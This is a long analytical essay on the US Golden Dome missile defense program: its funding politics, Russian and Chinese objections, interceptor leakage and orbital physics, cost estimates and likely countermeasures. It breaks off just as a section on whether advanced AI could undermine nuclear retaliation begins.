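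Flight tests are due to begin in 2027. To pass the second milestone, a team must launch an interceptor and bring it to a chosen point in space. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first will get another $40 million. The Space Force expects to pay $3.2 billion in prizes. Contracts for a full constellation would follow only if Guetlein's office decides that one is feasible, so the most controversial part of the order is still experimental.

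Getting more money has become difficult. The administration asked for $17.5 billion for fiscal 2027, but only $398 million of that was in the regular budget, and the other $17.1 billion depended on another reconciliation bill. In June, *'Not an option'* (Insinna, 2026) reported that two senior Republican appropriators, Senators Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, doubted such a bill would pass. In August Guetlein publicly appealed to Congress for funding (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). A year earlier the Pentagon had forbidden its officials to discuss the program. In November Rogers said that the $350 billion reconciliation bill the White House wanted was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

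The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), which Republicans control, released its own defense bill on November 16. Its summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $9.4 billion in regular funds for Golden Dome. With the $398 million, the program would get a little over half of what the administration requested. This is a cut on paper, as Lawrence (2026) presents it in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, but the program might be better off because the committee was offering regular money in place of money that was unlikely to arrive.

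The Senate Appropriations Committee supports Golden Dome but objects, mostly to how it is funded. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee argues that "one-time infusions of cash" cannot sustain long-term programs. It would abolish Golden Dome's special fund and move the money into ordinary accounts. It also wants an independent cost estimate within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

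Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Republicans will then be unable to pass a bill on party lines, so Golden Dome will need Democratic votes. In May 2025, Senator Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, told Pentagon officials that the "economics don't work" against an attack by hundreds or thousands of missiles.

The new majority could still keep much of the program. In the early 1990s, Democrats such as Sam Nunn supported ground-based defenses while opposing Brilliant Pebbles, and the new majority could make a similar choice. Tracking satellites and ground-based interceptors are useful against North Korea, while the space-based interceptors are unproven, expensive and easy to cancel before the larger contracts begin. The Senate bill also has $35.6 billion for other air and missile defenses, so most of the money for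 air and missile defense doesn't depend on whether Golden Dome survives.

### What Russia and China object to

Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin responded to the order in Moscow on May 8, 2025. In a 2019 statement, their governments had complained briefly that American missile defenses would have an "extremely negative effect" on stability. The new text, *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), is much longer and relies on the familiar first-strike argument.

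The two governments first object to American offensive weapons, specifically medium-range missiles near their borders and accurate conventional weapons that could destroy nuclear forces. They accuse unnamed nuclear powers of planning to strike first and then use missile defenses to stop "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". They do name Golden Dome, and call it a rejection of the "inseparable interrelationship" between offensive and defensive weapons, a phrase that resembles wording in the preamble to New START.

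They also object to putting interceptors in orbit and call for negotiations on their own draft treaty against weapons in space, which would presumably ban space-based interceptors. They warn that policies like the American one create "hardly surmountable obstacles" to nuclear arms control.

Russia and China ended the 2025 statement by promising to coordinate more closely on these questions. On May 20, 2026, Xi and Putin signed another joint statement in Beijing, on "further strengthening comprehensive strategic coordination", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping and Russian President Vladimir Putin Meet the Press* (2026).

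The broadest charge in the 2025 statement is that the United States wants "absolute strategic security", an accusation Chinese scholars had made before. The two governments contrast this with "indivisible" security, the principle that no state should protect itself at the expense of another.

The charge is fairly accurate about the order, because a United States that could stop any missile and was certain to be able to retaliate would be safe in a way that no rival was. It is less accurate about the program, because the first stage could not protect the country from a full Russian attack and nobody has shown that the second stage could.

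Russia and China are also poor advocates for the principle. Russia invaded Ukraine in the name of its own security. A CSIS survey of reactions to Golden Dome calls the Russian position on space weapons hypocritical, because Russia reportedly plans to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. China has tested an orbital weapon. This record weakens their standing to complain, but it doesn't reduce the threat they would face from a US first strike followed by interception of their surviving missiles.

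Both countries have missile defenses too. Russia's system around Moscow can intercept a limited number of ICBMs, and Russia has built the mobile S-500 to stop intermediate-range missiles. China has tested its Dongneng-3 interceptor against an intermediate-range target. Liang notes that neither country has announced plans for a large defense of its whole territory. He cites an Atlantic Council study which found that Russia concentrates on protecting its leaders, command posts and nuclear forces. Russia therefore already has roughly the kind of defense against decapitation that Guetlein wants by 2028, so it can hardly object to that goal in principle.

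### Doubts in Moscow and Beijing

Specialists in both countries take the order seriously but doubt that the United States can carry it out. Two Chinese scholars, writing in a journal with ties to the Ministry of State Security, called Golden Dome a "fundamental break" with the policies of Obama and Biden. They also pointed to weak American industry and problems with the next ground-based interceptor. Others expect cost overruns or wonder whether the program will outlast Trump.

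Russian analysts have the same doubts about money and politics. Andrei Kokoshin, a former secretary of Russia's Security Council, thinks the program depends on continued American borrowing and the continued success of Trump's movement. Aleksandr Ermakov, an analyst at a research institute in Moscow, guessed from leaks that the United States might intend to defeat attacks from North Korea and Iran but only reduce the damage from Russian and Chinese ones. Guetlein's speech in September 2026 suggests that Ermakov was at least half right.

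Despite these doubts, CSIS expects Russia and China to do more of what they are already doing, with China adding warheads and hypersonic weapons and Russia putting more money into Burevestnik and Poseidon. Kokoshin also wants better early warning. The survey concludes that Golden Dome may affect both countries' forces before its design is clear, and even if a later president cancels it. Chinese analysts in particular seem to care as much about what the order reveals about American intentions as about whether the interceptors will work.

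That is a reasonable way to plan, but it means that the United States could suffer some of the strategic drawbacks of a large shield without ever getting one. The order was public, sweeping and easy to write, and the more modest plan came twenty months later, in a speech at an industry event.

### The case for the shield

Henry Obering, a retired Air Force general, ran the Missile Defense Agency from 2004 to 2009, when it was installing the first interceptors in Alaska. In *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, Obering (2026) argues that those interceptors suit a smaller threat than the one the US now faces. American intelligence expects North Korea to have 50 ICBMs by 2035. He also thinks that cheaper launches, better sensors and faster computers have made a layered defense practical. He proposes an updated Brilliant Pebbles as one layer, with interceptors that share tracking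 data and divide the targets among themselves.

Obering wants enough interceptors to make an attacker doubt that its plan would succeed. He does not claim that the shield must stop every Russian or Chinese warhead. As with the Cold War version of this argument, the interceptors would also cast doubt on whether Russian and Chinese retaliation would succeed.

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation worries that if Russia or China were losing a conventional war, it might fire a few conventional or low-yield nuclear weapons at targets in the United States, hoping to frighten the president into a settlement without provoking full retaliation. He thinks a shield able to stop at least a hundred missiles would remove this option. A small attack would probably fail, and an attack large enough to get through would almost certainly bring the massive retaliation the attacker wanted to avoid.

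This is a better argument than most, because it doesn't require a near-perfect defense against a full attack. It also addresses a case where the threat of all-out retaliation is hard to believe. Few people would expect a president to destroy Russia, and lose American cities in return, over one low-yield explosion at a military base.

The attacker could instead strike an American base abroad or a fleet at sea, or use a low-flying cruise missile of the kind that Peters himself says most defenses would miss. A shield able to stop a hundred warheads would need 400 to 500 interceptors, about ten times the present number, if operators kept firing four or five at each target. Peters wants the system to survive several waves of attack, which would take more.

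In CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton openly favor American superiority and think that strong defenses would make Russia or China a little less willing to start a war. They also think the shield could prompt new arms control talks, arrangements for managing crises, or at least a discussion of what "strategic stability" means. They want the administration to be more open about the program's cost and to explain in its policy documents what it expects the shield to do and what it will leave to nuclear deterrence.

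A government can't easily use the same interceptors both to gain superiority and to bargain with rivals. Nixon could trade Safeguard because he was willing to give up most of it. Reagan wouldn't accept limits on SDI at Reykjavik, so he got nothing for it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump has expressed interest in nuclear talks with Russia and China, but if his administration considers Golden Dome too valuable to limit, the two countries have little reason to offer much for it.

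### Would a rival know the difference?

In 2028 a rival could probably distinguish a defense against decapitation from a nationwide one, because short-range interceptors around Washington can't protect Chicago and satellites can photograph their launchers. But Guetlein's first stage is also meant to stop attacks by rogue states, and that half of it already covers the whole country. The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose and plans to add 20 new ones from 2028, though even 64 would be far too few to stop a large attack.

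It is much harder to tell whether the first stage will remain small. Its main product is a network of satellites, radars and software, and the same network could direct 64 interceptors or several thousand. A similar warning from the Russian defense minister in 2000 proved too pessimistic, but it concerned large missiles in concrete silos. Obering notes that more than 8,000 Starlink communications satellites were in orbit by August 2025, nearly all launched within about six years. Space-based interceptors are more complicated than communications satellites, but a country that can launch so many satellites could quickly enlarge a working constellation of interceptors.

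American plans to expand Golden Dome are public. Guetlein has announced a second stage for 2035, and Trump's order asked for a list of places to "progressively defend" against attack by nuclear adversaries. A Chinese planner deciding today how many missiles China will need in the late 2030s would be careless to assume that the Americans will stop at the first stage.

Limits could help, but the obvious ones differ in how well a rival could check them:

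| Possible limit | How a rival could check it | What the United States would give up |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on long-range interceptors | Count silos by satellite, and inspect how many kill vehicles each interceptor carries | A shield against a hundred missiles |
| Short-range interceptors only near the capital and command posts | Photograph launchers, though mobile ones are easy to move | Protection for other cities |
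| No interceptors in orbit | Track satellites and watch for tests | Boost-phase defense |
| Long notice before leaving the agreement | No check needed | The freedom to expand quickly |

Counting silos would not be enough to verify the cap because, according to Obering, each of the new interceptors will carry several kill vehicles. Counting silos was not enough for MIRVs in 1972 either. Inspections like those in the 2000 draft protocol might solve the problem.

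The number would be harder to agree on. Russia has nearly 1,600 warheads on long-range missiles. If an American first strike destroyed 90% of them, about 160 would be left, and a shield that stopped 100 would let about 60 through. China has a little over 400 warheads on its ICBMs. A similar strike would leave it with about 40, plus any on submarines at sea, and the same shield might stop them all.

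Even a shield built only for North Korea could become a problem for China. If North Korea has 50 ICBMs by 2035, the United States will want to be able to stop 50 warheads, which is more than those 40. Chinese decoys are probably much better than North Korean ones, so the shield would probably stop fewer than 50 Chinese warheads, but China would be relying on decoys it had never used against a real defense. There may be no shield size that satisfies both American worries about North Korea and Chinese worries about the United States unless China has more warheads that can survive a first strike. Americans would then have to regard some of the Chinese buildup as acceptable, perhaps even useful.

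Interceptors in low orbit circle the whole planet, so any that pass over North Korea also pass over other countries at the same latitude. China's three new silo fields are all at about 40 degrees north, the same as North Korea. Russia's missile bases are farther north, beyond 50 degrees, so the United States could choose orbits that mostly avoided them. It could not cover North Korea without also covering China's silo fields, so a ban or a very low limit on interceptors in orbit would reassure China more than any promise about their purpose.

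Russia has asked for legally binding limits before, and the Senate has been hostile to them. Congress could restrict Golden Dome by law instead, for example by paying only for ground-based interceptors. This would be easier than ratifying a treaty, which needs two-thirds of the Senate, but it would reassure rivals less, because Congress has twice dropped its own limits on missile defense.

A ban on orbital interceptors would be easiest to negotiate before the 2027 flight tests, while no company has shown that its design works and the United States would be giving up little more than a research program. Once several companies have flown interceptors successfully, Russia and China would have to worry about how fast American factories could produce them if the agreement ended, so they would probably want to limit the factories too.

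## Could a missile shield stop a large nuclear attack?

Limits on interceptors are worth negotiating only if a shield built without them could stop much of a large attack, or if a rival feared that it could. How much a shield could stop depends on how often an interceptor hits its target and whether interceptors fired at the same warhead tend to fail together.

### How much gets through

Suppose that one interceptor hits with probability k, so it misses with probability 1 − k. If the defender fires n interceptors at a warhead, and a miss by one does not change the chances of the next, the probability that all of them miss is

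leakage = (1 − k)^n

If each shot has a 50 percent chance of destroying a warhead, firing once at each warhead lets half of them through, and firing four times lets about 6 percent through. Layers of defense combine in the same way. If three independent layers each stop 80 percent of the warheads that reach them, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, get through, which is about 8 of every 1,000.

A three-layer defense that let through about 8 of 1,000 warheads would perform far better than any existing system, but those 8 could still kill millions of people if they hit large cities. The same defense would have a 92 percent chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of ten. For an even chance of stopping all 1,000, each warhead's chance of getting through would have to be below 0.07 percent.

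The formula fails when interceptors miss for the same reason. Suppose the defender fires four interceptors with a k of 50 percent, but there is a 30 percent chance that its sensors have mistaken a decoy for the warhead, in which case all four head for the decoy. The leakage is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.06, or about 34 percent, and it would stay above 30 percent even if the defender fired a hundred interceptors.

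Layers can also fail together. If all three depend on the same tracking satellites and software, and these have a 5 percent chance of breaking down in a war, there is at least a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 warheads get through. A fourth layer on the same network would not reduce that risk. Layers are most useful when they have different weaknesses. Interceptors in orbit can attack before a missile releases its decoys, and short-range interceptors can wait until the air has stripped the decoys away. This difference is the best technical argument for combining both with midcourse interceptors.

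A defender could save interceptors by firing one, checking the result and firing again only after a miss. According to the American Physical Society panel, the United States has never tested its ground-based system this way. It has put 22 small infrared sensors on commercial satellites to detect the flash of a collision, but the panel doubts they could show whether the interceptor had destroyed a warhead or a piece of the rocket.

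### Decoys and the test record

An attacker can hide a warhead among decoys that are not exact copies of it. If the decoys have many different shapes and temperatures, and the warhead's appearance is changed too, the defender does not know what to look for. The kill vehicles on today's American interceptors first detect these objects as points of light about a minute before impact, and cannot make out shapes until the last few seconds.

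North Korea has shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage. If it did this with the last stage of an ICBM, the warhead would travel among pieces that look similar on radar. American intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that new missile powers would probably have simple decoys and jammers by the time they tested ICBMs, and that Russia and China were probably willing to sell the technology. Some decoys need flight tests, which other countries can watch, but engineers might be able to do indoor tests of a balloon that hides a warhead.

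Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the system in Alaska and California, has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. If it did as well in a war and its misses were independent, firing four interceptors at each warhead would stop 96 percent of warheads, and firing five would stop 98 percent. This is presumably why operators plan to fire four or five at each one.

The tests were much easier than a war would be. Only two used targets with the range of an ICBM. In every successful test, the testers chose a time when the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. When they included decoys, they made the decoys much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the kill vehicle to expect the difference. As of 2021, no test had included complex countermeasures, and no test has ever involved several attacking missiles at once. Testers have fired more than one interceptor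 at a target only once, when they fired two, so they have hardly tested whether one interceptor's miss makes another's more likely.

Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, and there are few spare interceptors. The Missile Defense Agency also has a reason to avoid tests it might fail, because it thinks successful tests make missiles less valuable to adversaries. The Navy, by contrast, launches about five Trident missiles a year.

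The Pentagon's testing office has concluded that GMD can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The Missile Defense Agency rejected the physicists' more pessimistic verdict when an earlier edition of their study appeared, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *No US missile defense system proven capable against ‘realistic’ ICBM threats*. The physicists accept, however, that the system may have some capability against the simplest attacks, and nobody involved thinks it could stop a large one.

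Buying more of the same interceptors would be very expensive. At four per warhead, 1,000 warheads would require 4,000 interceptors. These cost about $70 million each, for a total of $280 billion. If each warhead came with nine convincing decoys, the total would rise to $2.8 trillion.

Radars would also be a problem. The floating radar in the Pacific, one of the best American sensors for identifying warheads, is unsuitable for watching several missiles at once because its field of view is so narrow. An attacker could also blind radars with a nuclear explosion in space, a danger that worried Robert McNamara in the 1960s. According to the panel, a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometers would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometers wide. The large early-warning radars that GMD uses for tracking could not follow objects behind it. Higher-frequency radars might still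 penetrate parts of the cloud, but they would be less able to pick out the warhead.

### Why defense from orbit takes so many satellites

Hitting a missile while its motors burn avoids the problem of decoys, but an interceptor has to be based in orbit to reach a missile launched from deep inside Russia or China.

A satellite 300 kilometers up moves at nearly 8 kilometers per second and circles the Earth in about an hour and a half. Because the Earth turns underneath it, the satellite does not pass near a given launch site on most orbits, and when it does, it stays nearby for only a few minutes. The defender therefore needs many satellites spread around the planet to keep a few in range.

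In 2025 the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton proposed Brilliant Swarms, a system of up to 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kilograms each. The company estimated the cost at $25 billion. Henry Obering, the former Missile Defense Agency director who has argued for an updated Brilliant Pebbles, helped present the plan as a senior adviser to the company. Wright calculated how heavy the satellites would really have to be.

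He starts with a solid-fuel missile whose motors burn for 180 seconds. Satellites cannot reliably detect it for the first 30 seconds, until it has climbed to about 7 kilometers. The defender then needs about 15 seconds of tracking to estimate where an interceptor could meet it, so the interceptor can be fired no earlier than 45 seconds after the missile's launch. It must hit about 5 seconds before the motors stop, because otherwise the warhead will already be moving nearly fast enough to reach its target. That leaves 130 seconds for the interceptor's flight.

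The distance an interceptor must travel depends on how the satellites are arranged. Booz Allen described 20 orbits passing close to the poles, each with 20 groups of five satellites. China and Iran extend south to latitudes of 20 to 25 degrees, and at 25 degrees neighboring orbits would be about 950 kilometers apart. To leave no gaps, each group would have to cover everything within 950 kilometers. The missile would be 100 kilometers below the satellites when its motors stopped, so an interceptor would have to travel up to 955 kilometers.

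The interceptor must average 7.3 kilometers per second to cover 955 kilometers in 130 seconds. Its top speed must be higher because it needs time to accelerate. Wright assumes that it accelerates at 15 times the force of gravity. At that rate, it would spend about half the trip speeding up and would need a velocity change of 9.9 kilometers per second.

Fuel is what makes the satellite heavy. The kill vehicle weighs about 30 kilograms when empty in Wright's estimate. It has to steer toward a target that is itself accelerating, and the fuel and tanks for this bring it to 95 kilograms, more than Booz Allen's entire satellite. A booster then has to push those 95 kilograms out of orbit. According to the rocket equation,

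velocity change = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

An interceptor's starting mass grows exponentially with the required velocity change, because the rocket must carry fuel to accelerate the rest of its fuel. For a change of 9.9 kilometers per second, the interceptor weighs about 14 tons. Solar panels, shielding and other equipment for operating in orbit add 40 percent, for a total of nearly 20 tons.

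Wright also tried spreading the 2,000 satellites evenly along their orbits instead of grouping them. Each then has to cover a radius of only about 500 kilometers:

| Arrangement of 2,000 satellites | Time to decide whether to fire | Time to reach the missile | Longest distance | Velocity change | Mass of each satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of five | None | 130 seconds | 955 km | 9.9 km/s | 19,900 kg |
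| Groups of five | 30 seconds | 100 seconds | 955 km | Impossible at this acceleration | None would work |
| Spread evenly | None | 130 seconds | 510 km | 4.4 km/s | 855 kg |
| Spread evenly | 30 seconds | 100 seconds | 510 km | 6.6 km/s | 2,490 kg |

The lightest of these is still more than ten times as heavy as the heaviest satellite Booz Allen proposed. It also has a serious weakness, because over much of the sky only one interceptor could reach a given missile. Putting five interceptors at every point, as in the original plan, would take 10,000 satellites.

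Wright's results depend on his estimate of the kill vehicle's mass, which better electronics might reduce. The rest of the satellite would shrink in proportion, so halving the kill vehicle's mass would cut the satellite from 855 kilograms to about 430, still far above 80 kilograms.

Firing interceptors sooner would also help, and Booz Allen suggested that AI could track missiles well enough to allow this. Wright answers that a missile travels less than 10 kilometers between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, which is too short a path to tell much about where it is going. An interceptor fired on such a poor estimate would need extra fuel to correct its course.

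A defender might settle for smaller satellites and partial coverage. Wright finds that 2,000 satellites of 240 kilograms each would cover less than a quarter of the sky at a latitude of 45 degrees. The gaps would move with the satellites, but the orbits are predictable, so a country able to build an ICBM could work out when a gap would be overhead. Wright concludes that partial coverage is equivalent to no coverage. That is true against an attacker that can choose when to launch, but a country rushing to fire before incoming warheads destroyed its missiles might not be able to wait for a gap.

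### How many satellites, and at what price?

The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates the cost of a system that could do what Trump's order asks. Its design has four layers of interceptors, one of them in space. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the space layer has 7,800 satellites and can engage 10 ICBMs launched at nearly the same time, with two shots at each, so only 20 of the satellites have to be in position at once.

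Firing two shots at each of ten missiles would not guarantee stopping them all. If each shot worked 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all ten would be about 66 percent. The other layers of the defense would have to stop any missiles that got through.

Satellites this low last about five years because of slight air resistance, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for twenty years would take roughly 30,000. At an average of $22 million each, plus operations, the space layer would cost $743 billion of the $1,191 billion total. The remaining $448 billion would cover the ground-based layers, tracking satellites and other expenses.

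Two other groups have estimated how many satellites a defender would need. The American Physical Society panel studied attacks by North Korea. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) adapted a method that supporters of Brilliant Pebbles used in 1990. The table gives both groups' results for interceptors with a velocity change of 4 kilometers per second, which both consider realistic. The ranges reflect how quickly the defender fires.

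| Estimate | Missiles launched together | Burn time | Satellites | Satellites per missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Physical Society | 10 North Korean, liquid fuel | 289 seconds | 4,000–5,500 | 400–550 |
| American Physical Society | 10 North Korean, solid fuel | About 170 seconds | 16,000–36,000 | 1,600–3,600 |
| Congressional Budget Office | 10 ICBMs, two shots at each | 3–5 minutes | 7,800 | 780 |
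| Lair and colleagues | 4 North Korean, a possible future type | 100 seconds | 3,800–9,100 | 960–2,300 |
| Lair and colleagues | 110 Chinese, from the Hami silo field | 190 seconds | 23,000–33,000 | 210–300 |
| Lair and colleagues | 34 Russian Sarmats | 245 seconds | 2,400–2,900 | 71–85 |

The estimates for solid-fuel missiles differ widely. Lair and colleagues assume that interceptors reach full speed instantly, which they acknowledge favors the defender, and they model Chinese missiles that burn 20 seconds longer than the North Korean ones in the physicists' study. The physicists also require coverage without gaps, while Lair and colleagues use an average. The physicists' numbers are therefore the better guide to a defense that has to work every time, although they exclude the additional interceptors needed to protect Alaska and the northernmost American cities.

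The low figure for Sarmat is misleading because, for that missile alone, Lair and colleagues count a hit as a success even if it comes 100 seconds after the motors stop. By then a missile with ten warheads may have released most of them, and those would continue to their targets.

The Chinese estimate covers only Hami, one of three large silo fields in northern China. The Yumen field, with another 120 silos, is a few hundred kilometers away, so a launch from both at once would draw on many of the same interceptors. The Congressional Budget Office judges that either Russia's or China's current forces could overwhelm the office's design.

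### What an attacker can do about it

The easiest way to defeat interceptor satellites is to launch many missiles together from one region, since only the interceptors overhead can respond. According to the American Physical Society panel, replacement satellites would take about 200 seconds to move into place. An attacker has no reason to space its launches at least that far apart, which would let the defender treat each missile as a separate attack.

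Some of the missiles in a salvo could be cheap rockets with no warhead. A defender that fires 45 seconds after launch could not tell them from armed missiles. Lair and colleagues imagine that China might even wear down a highly automated constellation in peacetime by regularly launching research rockets whose exhaust resembles an ICBM's. Such a constellation could also attack a peaceful space launch by mistake.

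An attacker could also build missiles that burn faster, which would take longer to do but be a more lasting answer. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a missile only 5 percent heavier could finish burning in 100 seconds. An early advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative reportedly heard that 60 seconds was possible with a slightly smaller payload. On Wright's timeline, a 100-second burn cuts the interceptor's flight time from 130 seconds to 50. The area one interceptor can cover is proportional to the square of that time, so the defender would need almost seven times as many satellites, and more once the time for acceleration is included. A 60-second burn would leave 10 seconds, which is too short for any interceptor to do much.

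New missiles and the satellite constellation would both take years to build. The physicists expect that a system able to defend against ten North Korean missiles would take a decade or more. A rival would see the satellites going up and could design its next missile with them in mind.

The attacker could also destroy satellites before launching its missiles. Because the satellites fly low along predictable paths, a small rocket fired straight up can reach them. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory where Brilliant Pebbles originated, found that such rockets had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended Pebbles. The weapons that Russia and China have tested probably cost much more than those in the study. But the attacker only needs to open a hole in the constellation over its own launch sites for a few minutes.

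Russia has also deployed a truck-mounted laser, Peresvet, to dazzle the satellites that look for its mobile missiles. The laser might also be able to damage the sensors on interceptors. In February 2026 North Korea announced that it aimed to build "special assets" for attacking satellites. Lair and colleagues suspect these could include a nuclear-armed rocket, since it would not need to be aimed as precisely.

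Longer salvos and faster missiles make a rival harder to disarm without threatening anything new. In a crisis, attacks on satellites are more dangerous than either, because a government losing the satellites its interceptors rely on would have good reason to think that missiles were about to follow.

### The cost-exchange ratio

Paul Nitze's rule for the Strategic Defense Initiative was that adding defense had to cost less than adding enough offense to overcome it. Space-based interceptors fail this test by a wide margin in every estimate of defense against solid-fuel missiles.

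The American Physical Society panel estimated that defending against ten liquid-fuel missiles, with 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, would initially cost $100 billion to $180 billion, or $10 billion to $18 billion per missile. North Korea could add a missile for about $20 million, a figure the panel based on the American Minuteman III. The defender would spend 500 to 900 times as much as the attacker, a ratio the panel rounds to 1,000.

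The $20 million estimate is probably too low, because a new missile also needs a warhead, a launcher and a crew. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, the ratio would still be at least 50 to 1.

Lair and colleagues assume much lower prices for the defense. They put an interceptor at $1.3 million before launch, which they describe as the best case for the defender. The Navy pays close to $30 million for its newest SM-3, a ship-launched interceptor. Even at the lower price, their constellation for the Hami field would cost about $118 billion to deploy if interceptors fired 30 seconds after a Chinese launch, or a little over $1 billion for each of the 110 missiles. Replacing the satellites as they fell out of orbit would cost another $23.5 billion a year.

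These ratios apply to missiles launched together from the same region. An extra missile launched from the other side of the world would face satellites the defender had already bought. A submarine could therefore gain less from firing alone than from joining a salvo, though it would still benefit from its hidden location.

Whether a country should build a missile defense depends on more than how its cost compares with the attacker's. The United States is so much richer that it could choose to spend many times what North Korea does to protect a few cities, but it has no such advantage over China.

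### Do the estimates describe Golden Dome?

General Guetlein objects that the Congressional Budget Office is "not estimating what we're building" (Breaking Defense, 2026). He told an audience in Washington that the office "didn't come and ask us" about the design (Defense One, 2026). But the Pentagon has repeatedly refused to brief the office, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

The Pentagon objects on technical grounds that the estimate relies on old technology and ignores AI, advanced computing and directed energy. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs*, the budget office's David Mosher agrees that new technology could make some of the space systems cheaper over time, but says high-energy lasers in orbit are not ready. The American Physical Society panel does not expect lasers to be able to disable a boosting ICBM within the next 15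 years.

Tom Karako, a missile defense specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Congressional Budget Office had to assume how many interceptors Golden Dome would need and of what type. He credited the office with admitting that it does not know what the program will cost. He also said that no air defense can protect the whole country all the time. If so, a system with more modest aims could be much cheaper. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has produced estimates from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mostly on the space-based interceptors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

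These are good reasons not to treat $1.2 trillion as a forecast of what the Pentagon will spend, but they do little to show that a cheaper system could stop a large attack. Guetlein has told Congress that he will drop space-based interceptors if they are not affordable and can't be built in large numbers. He also said that the office's estimated price would not meet his targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO’s Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*. He and his critics therefore agree that interceptors at $22 million each would be too expensive, but disagree about whether industry can make them for much less.

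### What cheaper launch changes

Jeffrey Lewis, who worked on the 2026 model, told Scientific American that the "killer argument" against space-based interceptors in the 1980s was the need to launch thousands of satellites. Launching that many is no longer impossible, since SpaceX has about 10,500 Starlink satellites in orbit.

Cheaper launch cuts the total cost by a larger share when the satellites themselves are cheap. The Congressional Budget Office already assumes a launch price of $500 per kilogram, well below today's prices. Launch makes up less than 5 percent of the cost of its space layer, so even free launch would save little. Lair and colleagues assume cheap satellites and a launch price of about $4,200 per kilogram, so launch accounts for about 70 percent of their estimate for China. At $500 per kilogram, the initial cost would fall from $118 billion to about $45 billion.

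Cheaper launch would also make heavier and faster interceptors more attractive. In the same model, interceptors with a velocity change of 8 kilometers per second reduce the constellation for Hami from about 27,000 satellites to 7,000, but each weighs more than five tons. At today's launch prices, this smaller constellation costs more. At $500 per kilogram it would cost less, at about $28 billion, if each interceptor could be built for $1.3 million. That is very doubtful, but the example shows that falling launch prices could help the defender by more than the savings on launching the same constellation.

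Cheaper space launches make a defense against a few slow-burning missiles more plausible, but nothing the Pentagon has described in public could stop hundreds of fast-burning ones. Interceptors would have no more time to reach their targets and would still be vulnerable to rockets fired from below. A rival could also respond to a larger constellation by launching more missiles at once.

### Why rivals react to shields that may not work

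Russia and China can read these studies, and their own engineers have presumably reached similar conclusions. Yet the Congressional Budget Office thinks the two countries might enlarge their arsenals in response to a shield they could already overwhelm, to make sure they could still overwhelm it later.

Part of the reason is that a major weapon takes a decade or more to develop and should remain useful for at least another decade, as the American Physical Society panel points out. Planners therefore have to guess what defenses will look like twenty years ahead. Because their country's ability to retaliate is at stake, they tend to assume the worst.

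American secrecy encourages this. Guetlein says he reveals little about Golden Dome because of the threat from foreign intelligence. If the Congressional Budget Office cannot find out what the Pentagon is building, Chinese planners can hardly be sure that it is modest. The United States also wants its adversaries to believe that its interceptors work, and it cannot easily convince North Korea of this without also convincing China.

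The countermeasures may also work less well after a country has suffered a first strike. A large salvo requires many missiles and commanders who can still coordinate them, but the country might have only a few dozen scattered missiles left, with crews unable to contact one another. If the crews fired separately over an hour, each missile could face a fresh set of interceptors. A constellation that would fail against a full attack might then stop much of the retaliation. Critics of missile defense have worried about this possibility since the 1960s.

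Interceptors in orbit could also threaten a rival's satellites. The American Physical Society panel notes that their speed would make them powerful antisatellite weapons, which might reach even the high orbits where countries keep early-warning satellites. A rival might have to prepare for such an attack even if it doubted that the interceptors could stop its missiles.

Suppose China expects 40 of its ICBM warheads to survive an American first strike. If the shield stops 20 percent of them, 32 arrive, and if it stops 90 percent, 4 do. Nobody can know the true rate without a war, so officials looking at the same evidence should plan for different rates. An American official responsible for protecting cities should assume a rate near 20 percent and will ask for more interceptors, while a Chinese official responsible for retaliation should assume one near 90 percent and will ask for more missiles.

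## Could advanced AI make nuclear retaliation impossible?

Most estimates of what a missile shield could do assume that engineers will work at roughly today's speed and that hardware will cost roughly what it does now. AI that can do most scientific and engineering work could change both. It could also help a country destroy its rival's missiles before launch, leaving fewer for the shield to stop.

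In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to take away a rival's second-strike capability. A country could find and destroy the rival's nuclear forces, disable the networks that carry orders to them, or build a shield that stops whatever the rival launches. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable enough. They think the value of an AI lead depends largely on whether it can, because a country that can still retaliate is very hard to coerce on matters it cares about.

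### Three routes to the same end

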